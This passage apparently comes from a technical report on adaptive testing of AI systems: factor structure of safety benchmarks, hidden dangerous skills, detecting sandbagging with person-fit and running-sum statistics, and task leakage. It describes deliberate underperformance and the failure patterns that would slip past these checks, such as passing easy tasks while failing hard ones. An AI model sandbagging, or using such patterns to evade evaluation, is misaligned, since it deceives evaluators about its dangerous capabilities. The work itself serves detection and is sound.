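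Across the 134 models with complete results, one factor explained 47% of the variance between models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Some statistical criteria pointed to two factors and others to three, but they clearly ruled out a single factor.

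Models score well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on the third, with correlations of about −0.7, so averaging the three scores cancels out much of the difference between models. With 25 adaptively chosen questions, the estimated ranking on this average had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging raised the correlation to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal improved the ranking from 25 random questions more than any of the selection methods did.

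Short tests worked well on individual benchmarks. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen questions (1% to 3% of the full set) estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. But with 50 questions, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

A single number may work better for capabilities than for the behavioral tendencies these benchmarks measure. Truong and colleagues cite a study of 591 language models in which one general factor explained 66% of the variance across benchmarks. The remaining variance, roughly a third, could include an unusual strength in a dangerous skill.

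### A strength that the average hides

Suppose a cyberattack test covers two skills, finding security flaws and moving through a network unnoticed. Half the tasks require only the first skill, and half require only the second. All the tasks have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability at finding flaws | 0 | 2 |
| Ability at moving unnoticed | 0 | −2 |
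| Pass rate on flaw-finding tasks | 50% | 88% |
| Pass rate on network tasks | 50% | 12% |
| Overall pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted pass rate on a flaw-finding task of difficulty 1, using one ability | 27% | 27% |
| True pass rate on that task | 27% | 73% |

If the danger threshold for finding flaws is 1, system B is well above it, despite having the same overall score as system A. With ten tasks per skill, the gap between B's two pass rates would be obvious to anyone who compared them. A milder profile, with abilities of 1 and −1, would give pass rates of 73% and 27%. Their difference has a standard error of about 20 points, so an evaluator could easily miss it.

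A multidimensional model gives each system several abilities. With two, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where a₁ and a₂ show how much the task depends on each skill, and d sets its difficulty. A task that depends only on the first skill gives no direct information about the second. The evaluator therefore chooses the next task to reduce the joint uncertainty, which usually means switching to the skill it knows less about. If only one skill has a danger threshold, most of the trials should go to that skill. An adaptive test with a single ability has no such rule, and might take nearly all its tasks from one skill because they discriminate slightly better.

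Measuring two skills costs precision. Twenty even matches on one skill give a standard error of 0.45, while ten on each give 0.63.

Correlations between skills recover little of this loss. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between strictness and the handling of contextual harm. Suppose two skills have that correlation, and the evaluator's guess about each has a standard deviation of 1. Ten even matches on the first skill reduce the standard deviation for the second only to 0.84, and two direct trials of the second would do the same. Relying on the correlation can also hide unusual strengths, because it pulls the estimate for each skill towards what is normal for systems with a similar level of the other.

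In this model, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other. If a task depends equally on both, with a₁ and a₂ at 0.5 and d at 0, the model predicts that system B has a 50% chance of success. But a real attack may require the system to find a flaw and then move through the network, and B would succeed at both only about 10% of the time. B could still be dangerous if used by someone who already knows how to move through a network, so the evaluator should report the two abilities separately.

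An evaluator with results from only ten earlier systems can't use factor analysis to discover which abilities matter. It is better to define them in advance with experts' help.

### Failing on purpose

A system can also deviate from the curve deliberately by sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than it can, for example to avoid triggering restrictions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for a similar distortion in answers to 196 HarmBench questions. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made the models look safer than they normally are. Some models received this instruction for every question, some only for the category of harm they handled worst, and some only for questions containing a trigger phrase.

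The main check measures how improbable a pattern of results is. For each task, X is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the chance of passing predicted from the system's estimated ability. Adding up over all tasks gives

L = Σ [X × ln P + (1 − X) × ln(1 − P)]

The evaluator subtracts the expected value of L from the observed value and divides the difference by the standard deviation of L. A strongly negative result means the system failed tasks it was expected to pass, or passed tasks it was expected to fail. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the cut-off so that it flagged 10% of ordinary models.

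The check flagged 90% of runs in which the model changed its behaviour in one category, and 97% of runs with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious on every question, because the results looked like those of an ordinary model with a different ability. Catching these runs requires an earlier estimate of the model's ability. A second check, which compared that estimate with a new one from 40 questions, flagged 84% of them. Together, the two checks flagged 94% to 97% of runs of each type.

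There were only 30 or 31 runs of each type, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 98%. A false-alarm rate of 10% is also high if sandbagging is rare. If one model in 20 sandbags and the check catches 90% of them, only about a third of the flagged models are really sandbagging. Most importantly, the models in these runs sandbagged because they were told to. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models trained to evade the checks would probably be harder to catch.

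On a multiple-choice test, a score clearly below chance suggests that a system knows the answers and is avoiding them, because a system that knows nothing should do as well as chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small language models to underperform on questions with ten options. None scored significantly below 10% in any of four subjects. Two mostly ignored the instruction, and the third, Llama-3-8B, chose the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time whatever the question. When Cacioli told the models to pick the least likely answer, two of them scored as low as 2% to 3%, so those two could avoid correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) adds that a more capable model might disguise its preference for certain positions. The check doesn't work on long agent tasks, because the pass rate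 from guessing is already close to zero.

### Why even matches hide odd patterns

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried the pattern check only on tests with at least 100 questions. Running 10 or 20 trials gives much less data, and the usual choice of tasks, those on which the system has an even chance of success, makes the problem worse. With 20 such tasks, all of the roughly one million possible patterns of results are equally likely, so none can look suspicious.

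The formula gives the same answer. Each task contributes

P(1 − P) × [ln(P/(1 − P))]²

to the variance of L. This is zero for an even match and largest for tasks that the system passes about 92% or 8% of the time. The tasks that tell the most about ability therefore tell the least about whether the ability model fits.

*On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic* (Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues, 2007) reports this effect in simulated tests of 121 questions, where 18 randomly chosen answers were marked correct as if the test-taker had seen them in advance. For a weak test-taker with an ability of −2.5, the lZ statistic detected 95% of cases when question difficulties ranged from −2.7 to 2.7. It detected 1.5% when all the difficulties were between −2.7 and −2, which is below its false-alarm rate of 5%.

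Checks designed for adaptive tests also use the order of the results. van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000), in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, describe a running sum of the differences between actual and expected results. In its simplest form, the sum for unexpected failures is

new sum = min(0, old sum + X − P)

Ten straight failures on even matches bring the running sum to −5, even though each failure alone is unremarkable, so the sum could expose a system that stops trying halfway through. van Krimpen-Stoop (2001), in *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing*, found that running sums over groups of questions caught more misfits than other statistics. But each group needs about ten questions, so a test of 20 trials would have only two groups. Running sums over single results also work, but the evaluator must find the cut-off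 by simulation.

### Adding easy and hard tasks

A few deliberately mismatched tasks restore some of the chance to notice a problem, but make the score less precise. Suppose a system with an ability of 0 has 20 runs. If all 20 are even matches, the standard error is 0.45. If 14 are even matches, three have a difficulty of −3 and three have a difficulty of +3, the standard error rises to 0.52, about the same as with 15 even matches.

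In exchange, the evaluator gets six results that are easy to predict. A system with an ability of 0 has about a 5% chance of a surprise on each, meaning a failure on an easy task or a pass on a hard one. If two or more surprises count as an alarm, the false-alarm rate is 3%, or about 5% if the system's ability is really 1. A very strong system that could pass everything but deliberately fails half its tasks at random would look like a system with an ability of 0 on the even matches, but it would set off the alarm 89% of the time.

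A cleverer system could pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, as a weaker system would. It would then set off the alarm 3% of the time, as often as an honest system. To detect this, the evaluator would need an earlier record of the system's ability. For a new model, the closest substitute is its predecessor's ability. Suppose each model's ability is estimated from 20 even matches, and the new model is as strong as its predecessor but pretends to be 1.7 units weaker. The difference would be statistically significant about three times in four. If the new model is stronger but performs exactly at its predecessor's level, the comparison would not reveal that it is underperforming.

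An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. System B from the earlier example would set it off about half the time if the easy tasks tested its weak skill and the hard tasks its strong one. Meijer (2005), in *Robustness of person-fit decisions in computerized adaptive testing*, found that pattern checks differ in how well they work on tests of several abilities. Software crashes can also cause surprising failures. The evaluator should read the records of the surprising runs and repeat the easy tasks that the system failed, which takes little work compared with the rest of the test.

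### Leaked and overused tasks

Suppose a system has an even chance of passing each of 20 tasks, but five of the tasks leak and it now passes all five. Its expected pass rate rises from 50% to 63%, which adds half a unit to its estimated ability.

Public questions are the most exposed. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and found 13.8% of them online with their correct answers. Private tasks, which make up most of METR's suite, are safer, but adaptive selection exposes them unevenly because it repeatedly picks the most informative ones.

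Examiners measure this with the exposure rate, the share of test-takers who see a question. An exposure limit caps this rate, for example at 20%. How much the limit reduces precision depends on the size of the bank. Suppose each test uses 20 tasks, the bank's difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to +3, all tasks have a discrimination of 1, and every system has an ability of 0.

| Tasks in the bank | Exposure limit | Standard error without the limit | Standard error with the limit |
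|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.58 |

With 400 tasks, the evaluator can rotate among the 100 closest to the system's ability and lose only 4% of the information. If there are only 40 tasks, average exposure can't fall below 50%, and holding every task to that level amounts to choosing tasks at random.

The adaptive test ATLAS, by Li and colleagues, shows a similar trade-off. With a target standard error of 0.1, ATLAS gave every model all 77 MMLU questions about college chemistry. Raising the target to 0.3 cut the average exposure to 23%, but the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.03 to 0.12.

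Exposure limits were designed for people, who may tell each other about the questions. With AI systems, the text of a task may reach the developer's servers on every run, so exposure should be measured by how many developers have received the task. If a developer submits five models and each has an independent 20% chance of getting a particular task, the developer has a 67% chance of receiving it at least once. The limit should therefore apply to all of a developer's models together, unless the evaluator can run them on its own computers.

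Liu points out in *Compromised Item Detection for CAT* that limits also don't help with tasks that have already leaked. An evaluator can estimate a system's ability with and without the suspicious tasks and compare the results, but this is weak evidence in a short test. In the example with five leaked tasks, a system that had never seen them would pass all five by luck 3% of the time, and the evaluator would need to have suspected those five beforehand. Testing the system on new variants of the suspicious tasks gives a more direct answer, provided the variants are equally difficult.
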